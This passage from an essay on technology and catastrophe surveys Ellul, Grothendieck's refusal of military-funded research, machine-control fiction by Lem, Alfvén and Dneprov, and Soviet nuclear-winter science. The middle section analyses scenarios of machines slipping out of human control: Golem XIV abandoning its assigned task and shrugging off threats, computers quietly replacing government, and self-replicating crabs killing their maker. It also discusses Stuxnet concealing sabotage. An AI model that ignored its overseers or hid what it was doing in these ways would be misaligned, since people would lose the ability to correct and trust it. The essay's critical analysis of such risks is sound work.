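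Defenders of Ellul can explain each of these cases by saying that the abandoned method was not the most efficient. But if they can always give this answer, the theory is as irrefutable as Anders's law. It is testable only if someone states in advance what counts as efficient, and then it sometimes fails. It holds up best where a method has no ready substitute and where those who refuse it lose out to those who use it.

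### The charge of determinism

Critics have most often called Ellul a determinist, someone who believed that technology settles the course of history whatever anyone does. He denied it. In the American foreword he says that he is describing how societies behave as a whole, and that individuals remain free. Similarly, an insurance company can predict how many drivers will crash next year without claiming that any particular driver must. He adds that people gain freedom by recognising what constrains them and then overcoming it. He says his forecast would fail if enough people saw the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and resolved to change course, or if God intervened.

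The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust and superficial to treat Ellul as a doomsayer, and reads *The Technological Society* alongside his religious writings and his commitments. Ellul worked with young offenders, and in the 1970s he campaigned against plans to develop the coast of Aquitaine for tourism. This supports the paper's reading, since a fatalist would have had little reason to do either. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the American edition, thought the book made Spengler's *Man and Technics* look faded, and it is also less fatalistic than Spengler's.

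Ellul's denial is sincere, but it leaves a problem in the book's argument. If resistance by enough people could change the outcome, then technique is powerful but not autonomous, and Ellul should have said how many people it would take and what they should do. His account makes resistance difficult, because propaganda has already shaped the people who would have to resist, and any effective organisation they set up would itself be a technique. That leaves only God to change the outcome, so a secular reader has the same difficulty as with Berdyaev.

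### A mathematician stops work

Grothendieck (1928–2014) tested whether refusal was possible by trying it himself. He had rebuilt much of algebraic geometry and won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 1966. In 1970 he resigned from the Institut des hautes études scientifiques near Paris, which had been created around him, because it took money from the military.

Alexander Grothendieck had visited North Vietnam during the American bombing, and the war changed his view of science. In July 1970, in Montreal, he and some friends founded a group called Survivre ("Survive") to fight for the survival of the species and to free research from its ties to the army. He wrote in the group's journal (scanned by the Grothendieck Institute, 2024) that the higher scientists stood in society, the less they questioned the creed that all scientific knowledge is good. In another text (transcribed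 by the institute), he complained that many scholars boast of not caring about the effects of their work and call this "disinterested research". He added that mathematicians were especially prone to this and that he had been no exception.

In 1971, the group's journal printed part of a December 1970 discussion in Paris as *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* ("Are we going to continue scientific research?"). Grothendieck put the same question to hundreds of physicists and technicians at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, on 27 January 1972.

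He began with survival, arguing that none of the great threats to the species would exist in its present form if science had stayed where it was in 1900. He thought science was a necessary cause of these threats, though not the only one. This is true of nuclear weapons but only partly true of climate change, because people were already burning coal in large quantities in 1900. The argument also leaves out dangers such as pandemics, against which the science of 1900 offered little protection.

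The printed lecture, *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?*, then turns to why scientists do research. When Grothendieck asked colleagues, they mostly said that they enjoyed it or that somebody paid them. He had enjoyed it too, but was astonished to discover that most scientists experienced research as servitude, producing papers to get a job and then to keep their standing. He connected this pressure with the suicide, two weeks earlier, of a mathematician at Nantes whose students' theses a committee had rejected. He also blamed the prestige of science for persuading everyone else, perhaps 999 people in a thousand, that they knew nothing.

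For three months Grothendieck had been asking mathematicians how the mathematics of the past few centuries helped to satisfy real human needs, and nobody could tell him. This was more because of whom he asked than because mathematics met no such needs. Doctors were already using statistics to find out which drugs worked. Within a few years, number theory, then known for being useless, became the basis for encrypting messages. That example also partly supports Grothendieck, because it shows that mathematicians can't know what others will do with their results.

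### Objections from the floor

A fuller transcript from 2022 includes the debate that followed the lecture. One member of the audience asked how many people in the hall owed their lives to penicillin. He accused Grothendieck of absolute nihilism towards science and asked whether music had to be useful too. Stopping Einstein or the young algebraist Évariste Galois from doing research, he said, would not enrich the life of anyone else. The audience applauded him. (When somebody brought up Galois again later, Grothendieck answered that he was dead, poor man.)

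Grothendieck replied that hundreds of thousands of people in Vietnam had died because of the same science, and he also drew applause. He admitted that this reply was a little too easy. He argued more carefully that the basic biology behind a polio vaccine can also produce germs for warfare, whatever the biologist intended, and that experience showed such research could "always" be diverted and always was.

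Grothendieck also argued that the trouble would remain even in a world without armies. Doctors prescribed antibiotics for every cold because patients expected it, and so bred resistant microbes that would kill people later. Biologists already knew this was senseless, so more research would not solve the problem. This was the best argument of the evening, and it has held up well. But it supports using antibiotics sensibly, and Grothendieck agreed that a future society might keep them.

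Another questioner asked what greed, suicide and war had to do with science, since all three existed three thousand years ago. Grothendieck largely agreed, but maintained that without modern science, the survival of humanity might not have come into question until some centuries later.

Grothendieck expected scientific research to wither when industrial society collapsed, because people who had to grow their own food would not build particle accelerators. He did not propose to ban it. He thought industrial civilisation would last another ten, twenty or thirty years, perhaps one or two generations. Ellul disagreed completely, fearing that the system would last. By the time Grothendieck made this prediction, his group had renamed itself Survivre et Vivre ("Survive and Live"). It had decided that the problems of industrial civilisation could not be solved within it, and that the group's members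 should start living differently at once. As an example, he pointed to the New Alchemists, an American group that was developing small, productive ecosystems with the help of thousands of ordinary gardeners.

CERN went on to build larger accelerators and found the Higgs boson in 2012. The journal's sales rose from 1,300 in January 1971 to 12,500 in 1972, according to Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to modern technology, but it closed in 1975. Grothendieck had announced that he would open his course at the Collège de France with sessions on whether to continue research, and that their number would depend on the audience, according to a notice transcribed by the Grothendieck Institute. The Collège did not renew his post. He taught at Montpellier until 1988 and went back to writing mathematics, mostly on his own.

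Grothendieck's example changed little because a mathematician who resigned on principle could be replaced within months. He said at CERN that American universities were producing 1,000 to 1,500 doctoral theses in mathematics a year, with jobs for about a third of the graduates. He could achieve more than most by leaving because he was famous, and he said that only his name had been of any use to the cause.

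Two years later, biologists collectively halted some of their own research. In July 1974, a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments that spliced genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied, and the experiments resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Few laboratories could do such work yet, and no industry depended on it.

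## Could machines escape control without hating anyone?

A few years before Grothendieck asked scientists to stop, Stanisław Lem, Anatoly Dneprov and Hannes Alfvén were writing about machines that could carry on without scientists. The robots in Čapek's play hate the people they kill, but these three writers thought machines could get out of control without any ill will, as a side effect of bookkeeping, bad statistics or a shortage of scrap metal.

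### A machine nobody can inspect

Lem, who had studied medicine and learned cybernetics from Wiener's books, denied in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that thinking machines would ever revolt. He called the idea an old satanic myth and promised that no machine would become an "Electronic Antichrist". He thought people who feared one were assuming that a thinking machine must think like a person. He allowed that a very complicated machine might develop something like a personality, but he expected it to be utterly unlike ours. He still expected "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today".

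Lem had in mind a machine that would amplify intelligence, an idea he took from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. A digger multiplies its driver's strength perhaps a hundredfold. Lem estimated that a device that did the same for the mind would have an IQ of about 10,000, compared with a human maximum of 180 or 190. That number means very little, because IQ ranks people against one another and no one scores anywhere near 10,000, which is 660 standard deviations above the average on the usual scale.

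The design problem is more serious. Lem argued that a programmer who writes out every step puts into the machine only what he already understands, so he cannot build anything cleverer than himself. That goes too far, since programmers wrote most of Deep Blue's chess rules by hand, and in 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, which none of them could have done. But his argument is more convincing for tasks that nobody knows how to break into steps.

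Lem's solution was to do without the design. A man can jump a ditch without measuring gravity or the strength of his legs, because his brain does the equivalent of the mathematics, even though he could not write it down. Lem suggested that engineers could similarly feed signals into some complex material, watch what came out and keep whatever worked. Cyberneticists called such a device a black box. Researchers had already fed powdered iron to ciliates, single-celled swimming creatures, and influenced their movements with a magnet. The resulting system was useless, but people could control it even though nobody could have drawn a plan of its parts.

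No one understands every device in a modern society, but every device has someone who understands it, so society as a whole has the knowledge. Lem saw that black boxes would end this, because even their makers would not know how they worked and would have no pressing reason to find out.

Lem had little idea what the black boxes would be made of, but he had hopes for colloids and living cells. nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits him with seeing that evolved designs would beat rule-based ones. The training of today's AI systems shows he was right about that. These systems are not exactly black boxes, since anyone with access can read every number in them, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

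### Letting the box run the country

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, had proposed running a steel mill with such a box. It would monitor prices, wages and orders, and reorganise the mill whenever something upset its balance, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. But a body's only standard is survival, so Lem asked whether the mill might destroy its competitors. Beer left such questions to a board of owners, but the box would already be deciding them whenever it cut wages or laid people off. It would hardly be regulating anything if it needed the board's approval first, but without that check one mill might do its job so well that it bankrupted all the others and brought down the economy.

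A second black box could supervise the first ones and make them respect labour law. Lem gives this second box a decent goal (the general standard of living) and sensible safeguards. It must publish every change it plans, and a human advisory board can veto any of them.

He then imagines that the box forecasts more births than the economy can support. It proposes adding a chemical to the water supply that would leave women able to conceive on only a few days a year, but the board refuses. Later the box finds that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it reports this. The board has the medicine tested on animals, finds no effect on fertility and drops the matter, so the box encourages everyone to take it. The medicine causes a mutation that lowers fertility only in combination with another mutation, which comes from a popular baldness remedy. The animal tests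 missed this because the animals had not taken the remedy. The box used the correlation it found and concealed nothing, because it has no information about genes.

An early trial would miss the harm because very few couples would carry both mutations. Suppose, more simply than in the book, that a couple has trouble conceiving when the woman carries the first mutation and the man carries the second. If 1% of women carry the first, 1% of men carry the second, and couples form at random, one couple in 10,000 is affected. If both figures rise to 50%, one couple in four is affected, so the harm becomes 2,500 times as common while each mutation becomes 50 times as common.

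The correlation is a weaker part of the story. People who look after their teeth tend to be richer, and richer people often have fewer children anyway, so the box might promote the medicine for decades without effect. But a box that learns from results would drop the policies that failed until, after enough trials, it was left with ones that worked for reasons nobody had looked into, which is close to what Lem feared.

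He admitted that the example was primitive. The medicines and the short tail he imagined on every sixth child a century later only illustrate his argument that a list of forbidden actions cannot protect a society from effects nobody has thought of. In reality, this kind of harm would require a regulator with power over many parts of life, a goal that leaves out things people care about, and side effects that appear late.

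Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a milder case in 2019. American health systems were using a program that picked patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Doctors and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier, although it had no data on race. Nobody had intended this bias. The researchers discovered it from outside by comparing the scores with medical records, and they could largely correct it by predicting illness instead of cost. So people can correct a machine they do not understand, provided the damage shows up in the records soon enough and somebody still has the authority to change it.

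Lem wanted black boxes used only to train social scientists. He wrote that decisions "should always remain in human hands", but did not say what would keep them there.

### How advice turns into rule

In *The Tale of the Big Computer*, Alfvén (1966) describes people handing decisions over to computers, mostly because it is convenient. The process begins with a manager who has to choose between three plans. The computer reports that one will lose money, one will make a little and one will make a lot, so he picks the third. The calculation is far too complex for him to check, and the computer is always right. When he goes on holiday, he therefore leaves the choice to the computer, which needs less than a microsecond. Before long it is also reading the machinery catalogues, following the markets and drafting the plans. Once computers do the buying, a salesman's charm is useless, so suppliers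 have to automate their sales departments as well.

Computers also replace the government in Alfvén's story. Ministers take five years to notice a change in society and five more to act, so their laws arrive ten years late. When technicians propose a new computer to reorganise the administration, the ministers fail to see from the wiring diagram that it will replace them, and they approve it. Every citizen then becomes a member of parliament, but people lose the ability to use the rights they still have. Computers rank the proposals, always listing the best as No. 1, and people can buy a machine that automatically votes for No. 1 and against everything else, though anyone may switch it off. A convicted person may appeal if he can find an error in the miles of punched tape that record his trial.

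One day the whole network fails. Within a year most of humanity has died of hunger and cold, and survivors are raiding museums for axes. The narrator isn't sure whether the network was unstable or rival groups of administrators fought over the central computers, in a war that could have lasted less than a second. The survivors blame human greed for power, so they automate the maintenance of computers and then their manufacture, until about a hundred linked machines can build others from ore that machines have mined. This is a strange response to a disaster that killed people because they depended on computers, but it is believable because people had been the least reliable part of the system.

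By the end, people do nothing that society needs. Supercomputers are calculating how many people to keep, and the narrator wonders "whether our society can afford mankind". He expects the computers to be considerate, because people kept some of their horses after the engine was invented. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

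The narrator, whom SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* describes as a computer or perhaps a human, does not necessarily speak for the author. The claim that evolution was aiming at computers all along is an old joke, which SF Encyclopedia traces to a 1932 story by John W. Campbell. The "theorem" that human brains are too slow to organise society is also a joke, although the complaint about late laws has some merit. The serious argument is in the plot, where each handover is reasonable by itself but nobody ever decides on the whole series. According to Manifund, a funding platform, the book began as a bedtime story for children and stirred up a debate among politicians and intellectuals. The American paperback's blurb, which appears in Schlock Value's *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* (2013), advertises a "nightmare battle" between the last humans and the computer, but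 the novel contains no such battle.

For the plot to work outside fiction, people would first have to lose the skills they hand over. There is some evidence of this. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before they began using AI to spot them, and in 22% when they later worked without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the drop. But when Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds in April 2025, engineers restored most of it by the next morning. They still knew how to restart a grid, and they had hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power.

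Machines would also have to maintain and reproduce themselves, from mining the raw materials to making the chips. Finally, something with authority would have to treat people as an expense. The comparison with horses is doubtful here, because people can own the computers and live on the proceeds without working, as pensioners do, while horses never owned the farm. Alfvén also answers this objection. In his novel, computers run the courts that would enforce people's ownership.

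### A strategist that loses interest

Lem returned to very intelligent machines in *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981. In the book, the American military spends decades building computers to take over its strategic planning, including the Golem series, whose full name contains the words "Ethically Stabilized". The fourteenth Golem announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's place in the world, and threats to dismantle it have no effect. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures scholars on the defects of human beings and eventually stops talking to them.

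The argument is in the fictional history that introduces the lectures. The generals wanted a mind that could out-think any enemy, so its builders had to give it great freedom to rework its own thinking, and they lost control over what it would think about. The machine rebels only by losing interest in the work it was built for, without hating anyone.

Greater intelligence need not make a machine abandon its task, though Lem makes this look inevitable for any mind above a certain level. A machine will drop its task only if it can judge the task by some other standard, and intelligence alone does not supply one. Chess programs, for example, have improved enormously without abandoning chess. Golem's indifference is harmless mainly because it wants so little. An equally indifferent machine that needed the farmland could harm the people who depend on it.

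### The crabs' only rule

Dneprov's machines have almost no intelligence. Larque Press' *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018) describes Dneprov as a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Sokol (2023) dates "Crabs on the Island" to 1958 and compares it with "Second Variety", a story by the American writer Philip K. Dick about weapons that build and improve themselves.

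The experiment takes place on a bare tropical island less than two miles across. In the opening, which appears in Biblioklept's *Read “Crabs on the Island,” sixties Soviet sci-fi by Anatoly Dneprov* (2019), a military engineer called Cookling and his assistant Bud spend three days spreading bars of iron, copper and zinc over the island. Then they unpack a metal crab that weighs no more than ten pounds and runs on sunlight, and Cookling says they are going to test Darwin.

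Schlock Value's *“Crabs Take Over the Island” by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021) recounts the rest of the story. The crab eats metal and builds a second crab, and both keep building. Cookling plans to drop them on an enemy, whose tanks and guns they would turn into more crabs. When Bud asks how to keep them from doing the same to their own side, Cookling says that people can work that out later. Each copy differs slightly from its parent, and once the metal bars run out, Cookling sets the crabs against one another so that evolution will improve the design.

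How much a crab multiplies depends only on how much metal it gets, regardless of whose metal it is. Cookling wanted a weapon against tanks, but with the bars gone, most of the metal left on the island is in other crabs, so selection now favours crabs that are good at eating crabs. Small, quick ones do well for a day, but they have saved weight by having no batteries, so they stop at sunset and bigger ones eat them in the dark. The shortage also favours crabs that find the last scraps of metal, including those in Cookling's teeth. The crabs ignore Bud, but they hunt Cookling down and kill him for that metal. Near the end, a giant crab appears whose jaws make up almost half its body.

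Dneprov argues that copying, variation and scarcity are enough to turn a device away from its maker's purpose, even if every part works as intended. If ten-pound crabs doubled in number every day, they would use up the first ton of metal in about eight days, and in 39 days they would use as much steel as the whole world now makes in a year. In practice, crabs in the middle of the crowd would soon have nothing to eat, and growth would slow, limited by how fast crabs could walk to more metal.

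The rest of the story is only depiction, especially the speed at which the crabs change. A random error in a machine nearly always makes it worse, so new kinds of crab would hardly appear within days. Outside the story, a crab would have to make all its parts from what it found, including electronics, which today take a whole industry to produce. It would have to build more than one working copy, on average, before it broke down, and those copies would have to inherit its changes. The crabs would also have to make copies faster than people destroyed them.

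Programs meet these conditions more easily than physical machines do, because a computer already contains everything a copy needs. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread from one computer to another. He was afraid that people would block it by setting their machines to report falsely that they already had it, so he made it install itself one time in seven even on machines that reported having it. The program was not designed to damage anything, but this rule let copies pile up until the machines stalled. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at that time.

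Two years later the ecologist Tom Ray let small programs copy themselves, with random errors, in a closed part of a computer's memory. His first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites that Ray had not designed soon appeared. They were 45 instructions long and could not copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying code. They flourished because space in memory was scarce and shorter programs took less time to copy.

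### Flies and synthetic insects

In Lem's novel *The Invincible*, also from 1964, the same process has been running for millions of years. A spaceship lands on a desert planet to look for its sister ship, and its crew finds that the other crew died surrounded by food, with minds as blank as babies'. One of the scientists suggests that robots left behind by visitors from another star went on repairing and rebuilding themselves, and competed for energy and materials. The big, clever ones lost to metal flies, which are almost mindless individually but gather into clouds when disturbed and produce magnetic fields strong enough to wipe the memory of a brain or a computer. The crew sends its most powerful machine against a cloud, but the machine comes back out of control and they have to destroy it. Rohan, the ship's second-in-command, comes to feel that taking revenge on the flies would be as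 senseless as taking revenge on the weather.

The memory-wiping is fantasy, since hospital scanners put patients in very strong magnetic fields every day without erasing their memories. Lem argues that evolution favors whatever lasts, and that intelligence is only one way of lasting, and one that takes a lot of resources. Ants outnumber people by more than two million to one, yet they have driven people out of few places. The flies had a planet almost to themselves after their makers were gone, and real machines would need a very long time without interference to get that far.

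In the 1980s Lem suggested why people might build the swarms themselves, in an essay written as a summary of an imaginary history of twenty-first-century weapons. In that history, each new aircraft or tank costs more than the last, so states can afford fewer of them, and each one becomes a better target. Most of a soldier's work takes no more intelligence than an insect has, so armies switch to clouds of tiny synthetic insects, which are cheap and hard to hit. Their attacks can look like acid rain or an epidemic, and governments can no longer tell whether they are at war.

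He was right about cost. In Ukraine, drones worth a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks worth millions. But factories make these drones, people have flown most of them, and because they do not reproduce, they cannot evolve away from their makers as the crabs did. His prediction about hidden attacks came true through software. Around 2009, a program called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the control room's instruments showed normal readings. Nobody outside the operation identified the program until the following year.

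## What did Soviet scientists argue, and what were they allowed to publish?

Soviet scientists argued that nuclear war could end civilisation, and some thought it could end all life on Earth. The party leadership blocked an article on this in 1954, and Andrei Sakharov lost his post over an essay in 1968, but in the 1980s the state was sending scientists abroad to give much the same warning. Two other men, Iosif Shklovsky and Akop Nazaretyan, asked whether technical civilisations in general tend to destroy themselves. (Fiction had more room, and Dneprov could publish his story about self-copying crabs in 1958.)

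The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945) had raised the danger in a 1922 preface to his collected essays, when nobody knew how to release atomic energy. A Russian library journal has reprinted the preface as *My podkhodim k velikomu povorotu v zhizni chelovechestva* ("We Are Approaching a Great Turning Point in the Life of Humanity"). Vernadsky was sure that people would get this energy, though it might take a few years or a century. He asked whether they were mature enough to use it for good and not for self-destruction, and told scientists to feel responsible for the consequences of their discoveries.

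In the passage, which is a few lines long, Vernadsky asks a question but does not argue for an answer. He thought the discovery was inevitable, so he did not consider refusing to make it. He founded a radium institute that year, and in 1940 he pressed the Academy of Sciences to set up a commission on uranium.

### The article that nobody printed

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Pacific. Its yield was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, three times what its designers had predicted, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. On 12 March Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said in an election speech that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. TIME's *Facing the Facts* noted that this was news to the Russians, whose leaders had always told them such a war would destroy capitalism.

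By the end of March, four senior scientists in the Soviet bomb project, led by the physicist Igor Kurchatov, had drafted an article called "The Danger of Atomic War and President Eisenhower's Proposal". Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the project, helped to write it and sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, on 1 April. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe this in a bulletin of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Malyshev suggested that the article be signed by four other scientists who were known abroad and had nothing to do with bombs. Readers would then not have known that bomb scientists wrote it, which was the best reason to take it seriously.

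The scientists reasoned that fusion allows a bomb of almost unlimited power and that there is no practical defence against it, so a large war would devastate every country that fought in it. Wind would also carry radioactive material around the world, and rain and snow would bring it down. They calculated that existing weapons could contaminate a significant part of the Earth's surface to a harmful degree. They expected that within a few years there would be enough weapons to make life impossible everywhere, which they thought would take about a hundred hydrogen bombs. They concluded that mankind faced "an enormous threat of the termination of all life on Earth".

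The figure of a hundred bombs was far too low. Between 1945 and 1980 the nuclear powers exploded about 440 megatons in the atmosphere, as much as 29 Bravo bombs. In the worst year, the fallout gave the average person about a twentieth of the dose they received from natural radiation. A hundred Bravo bombs would have produced more than three times as much fallout, all at once and much of it near cities, and could have killed hundreds of millions of people. They would almost certainly not have killed everyone, let alone every living thing. Malenkov's statement about civilisation is easier to defend, because destroying most large cities might be enough to make it true.

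He may have known the scientists' argument before he spoke. The draft mentions American announcements of two hydrogen bomb tests, the second of which took place on 27 March, so it can't have been finished before the speech. But Smirnov and Zubok think Kurchatov or Malyshev could already have told him what was in it.

Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were competing with Malenkov for power, and in April they attacked him for the speech. He retracted it before the end of the month, announcing that any Western atomic attack would lead to the collapse of capitalism. One or both of his rivals presumably vetoed the article too. The part about the end of life went into the archive, but that spring Molotov used the scientists' objections to President Eisenhower's plan for sharing civilian atomic energy in his official reply to Washington. They had objected because power stations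 produce plutonium for bombs.

At a party meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev called Malenkov's claim "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody must perish in a war, and said it would be better to supply people with coffins now. Molotov's objection doesn't answer the scientists, since a war can be deadly without being inevitable, and people who believe it would kill them have more reason to prevent it. Khrushchev's complaint that Malenkov was spreading hopelessness was stronger, because if a government calls war unthinkable, its threats may no longer work. Jaspers would not promise to put survival first for the same reason.

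Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955. By July, Soviet leaders were privately repeating his public warning about nuclear war. At the Geneva summit, Marshal Zhukov told Eisenhower that if each side dropped 300 or 400 bombs, one could imagine what would happen to the atmosphere. Smirnov and Zubok assume that Khrushchev had approved this. In 1956 a party congress dropped the doctrine that another world war was inevitable, and the Chinese leadership later quarrelled with Moscow over how much a nuclear war would destroy. It is unknown whether Khrushchev had believed his own attack on Malenkov. Though he understood the danger, he exploited it in November 1956, when his government reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them.

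### Sakharov and the division of humanity

Sakharov had supplied the main idea for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1957, at Kurchatov's suggestion, he estimated that radiation from nuclear tests would kill about 10,000 people per megaton over several thousand years. The figure assumes that harm is proportional to dose even when the dose is tiny, which nobody has been able to confirm or rule out. This time the state published the warning. Khrushchev personally approved a popular version, which came out in 1958 in Soviet magazines for foreign readers while he was calling on the West to stop testing.

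Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* recounts that Sakharov urged Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev refused, and Sakharov then helped design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October. Sakharov estimated that the explosion would eventually kill half a million people.

Sakharov's essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom* began circulating in April 1968 in samizdat, the typed copies that Soviet readers passed from hand to hand. A Dutch newspaper printed it in early July and the *New York Times* later that month. He lost his security clearance and his position at the secret weapons laboratory. According to figures in his memoirs, publishers abroad produced more than 18 million copies in two years. The Council of Europe's *Andrei Sakharov and human rights* (2010) repeats this number.

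Sakharov listed three technical facts that made nuclear war a danger to humanity's existence: the power of the bombs, the low price of the rockets that carry them, and the practical impossibility of stopping a massive attack. He wrote that a three-megaton warhead destroys about thirty times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did. This agrees with the usual rule that the area grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, since the warhead is about 200 times as powerful and 200 to the power of two-thirds is about 34. He opposed missile defences, which the Hoover Institution reports he considered illusory and provocative. Khrushcheva (2022), Khrushchev's great-granddaughter, quotes him as writing that war on this scale could no longer be a continuation of politics and would be "universal suicide".

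Sakharov based the rest of the essay on two theses. The first is that the division of humanity threatens it with destruction, because divided states cannot deal with war, hunger or pollution. He expected carbon dioxide from coal to reach a dangerous level sooner or later. He also warned that if waste grew by 10% a year, there would be twenty thousand times as much in a century. (Annual compounding gives about 13,800 times. He probably used the continuous formula, which gives about 22,000.) His remedy was for the socialist and capitalist systems to grow more alike until they could cooperate.

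The second thesis is that people need the freedom to obtain information, debate and resist official pressure. He argued that without this freedom, mass myths spread and demagogues use them to establish dictatorships. He needed both theses because a united humanity without free thought would be the world dictatorship that Jaspers feared.

The 1954 affair supports his argument, though he could not have mentioned it. If Soviet physicists had been free to discuss Kurchatov's figure of a hundred bombs, someone would probably have found the error, and the public would still have learned that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. But free debate only helps people notice a danger, and they may go on competing anyway. The United States had free debate and still built over 30,000 warheads by the mid-1960s.

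### How cold would it get?

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from burning forests and cities after a nuclear war would block most of the sunlight. Nikita Moiseev had set up two groups at the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow in the late 1970s, and in one of them Vladimir Aleksandrov had already built a model of the atmosphere and ocean that they could use to test this idea.

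In *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, Tarko remembers Aleksandrov presenting the results in Helsinki in September 1983. Afterwards, an elderly Finnish philosopher told Tarko that he had gone through the whole war and had never been so scared. Tarko calls him "von Richt", but he was almost certainly von Wright. Ten years later, von Wright sounded much calmer about human extinction.

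According to Robock (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov were the first to study nuclear winter with a three-dimensional climate model. Goure, who wrote for the US Defense Nuclear Agency and was quick to suspect propaganda, describes the model in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986). They had adapted it from a 1971 American model, and it divided the globe into cells of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. This gave about 360 columns of air, each with two layers reaching up to about 12 kilometres. Their computer had less memory than an IBM personal computer.

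Aleksandrov and Stenchikov assumed a war of 10,000 megatons whose smoke immediately covered almost the entire Northern Hemisphere. They set the smoke's optical depth, τ, a measure of its thickness, at 7. If τ counts only absorption, the share of light from an overhead sun that gets through is e<sup>−τ</sup>, or 0.09%. But 7 was too high for absorption alone, because the American figure they had borrowed also included light that smoke and dust scatter, much of which still reaches the ground. In 1985, Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, corrected τ to 2.2, which raised the share to 11%, about 120 times as much.

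| Calculation | τ | Light getting through | Average cooling at its worst | Back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, 10,000 megatons | 7 | 0.09% | 15°C | up to a year |
| 1984, 100 megatons on cities | 3 | 5% | 15°C | about 90 days |
| 1985, corrected, smoke starts low | 2.2 | 11% | 8–9°C | about 50 days |

These are averages for the Northern Hemisphere over roughly the first three weeks. In the early results, some places cooled by as much as 50°C. The cooling changed much less than the light did, because once smoke has blocked 95% of sunlight, more smoke causes little further cooling in the first few weeks. This is also why a war with a hundredth of the explosive power looked almost as bad at first. The 1985 calculation also accounted for rain washing out some of the smoke.

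Moiseev concluded from the 100-megaton case that a few months of such cold would end life on Earth. The temperatures do not support this conclusion, and life has survived worse, including the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A summer without sun would ruin the northern harvest and might starve billions of people, but many plants would survive as seeds, and some people in the far south would probably survive too.

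Tarko insists that Soviet and American scientists reached their results independently, but he also reports that a group of climate scientists, Aleksandrov among them, agreed early in 1983 on how much smoke there would be, how high it would rise and how large its particles were. The agreement between the two countries' results was therefore a check only on how the atmosphere responds to smoke, not on the amount of smoke. Moiseev admitted in 1984 that the amount of soot was the hardest problem. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko told a Moscow meeting that year that there had been too much duplication, and proposed looking for evidence in past climates. In one such case, in the summer of 1915, Siberian fires spread smoke over 6.8 million square kilometres and cut sunlight in the region by 35%. Crops suffered, but average temperatures hardly changed. That smoke was much thinner, though, with an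 effective τ of about 0.4.

Twenty years later Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, in *Yadernaya zima v sovremennoy modeli klimata pri sushchestvuyushchikh yadernykh arsenalakh*, simulated nuclear winter with a modern climate model and found that the consequences were still catastrophic. In their simulation, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by 7 or 8°C for several years. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and the 1983 model did not include a stratosphere. So the early work exaggerated the darkness and underestimated how long the cold would last. Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would send up.

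Few people in the Soviet Union heard about this research on the climatic effects of nuclear war. The first paper came out in English. *Ob odnom vychislitel'nom eksperimente, modeliruyushchem klimaticheskie posledstviya yadernoy voyny* (Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1984) appeared in Russian, as five pages in a mathematics journal. Tarko recalls brief newspaper notes that relied on Western sources, a few scientific articles and two scientific books, but no popular book or pamphlet. Meanwhile, Aleksandrov addressed the US Senate and met the Pope. Goure found that the corrected figures appeared only in English and that Soviet writers kept citing the 1983 ones. He suspected propaganda, which explains the continued use of the old figures well but is not evidence against the physics, which Stenchikov himself had corrected in print.

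Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid on 31 March 1985, and nobody has found out what happened to him. A Soviet book published in English that year described his model at length without naming him.

### Shklovsky and the silent sky

Shklovsky (1916–1985) was the astrophysicist who did most to make the search for extraterrestrial intelligence respectable in the Soviet Union. His book *Universe, Life, Intelligence* (1962) went through six Soviet editions. In 1976 he changed his mind and published an article arguing that humanity is probably alone in the galaxy. He wrote that far fewer places were suitable for life than astronomers had thought, and that existing radio telescopes could have picked up artificial signals from several hundred light years away.

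Censors let the article through, but readers were furious. Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *"Otstupnichestvo" astrofizika Iosifa Shklovskogo* (2021) reports that they accused Shklovsky of obscurantism and of betraying the ideas for which Giordano Bruno had died. Shklovsky ended the article with an appeal, arguing that if people are the only intelligent beings in a huge part of the universe, they carry a much greater responsibility, and barbaric wars and the suicidal destruction of their environment become inexcusable.

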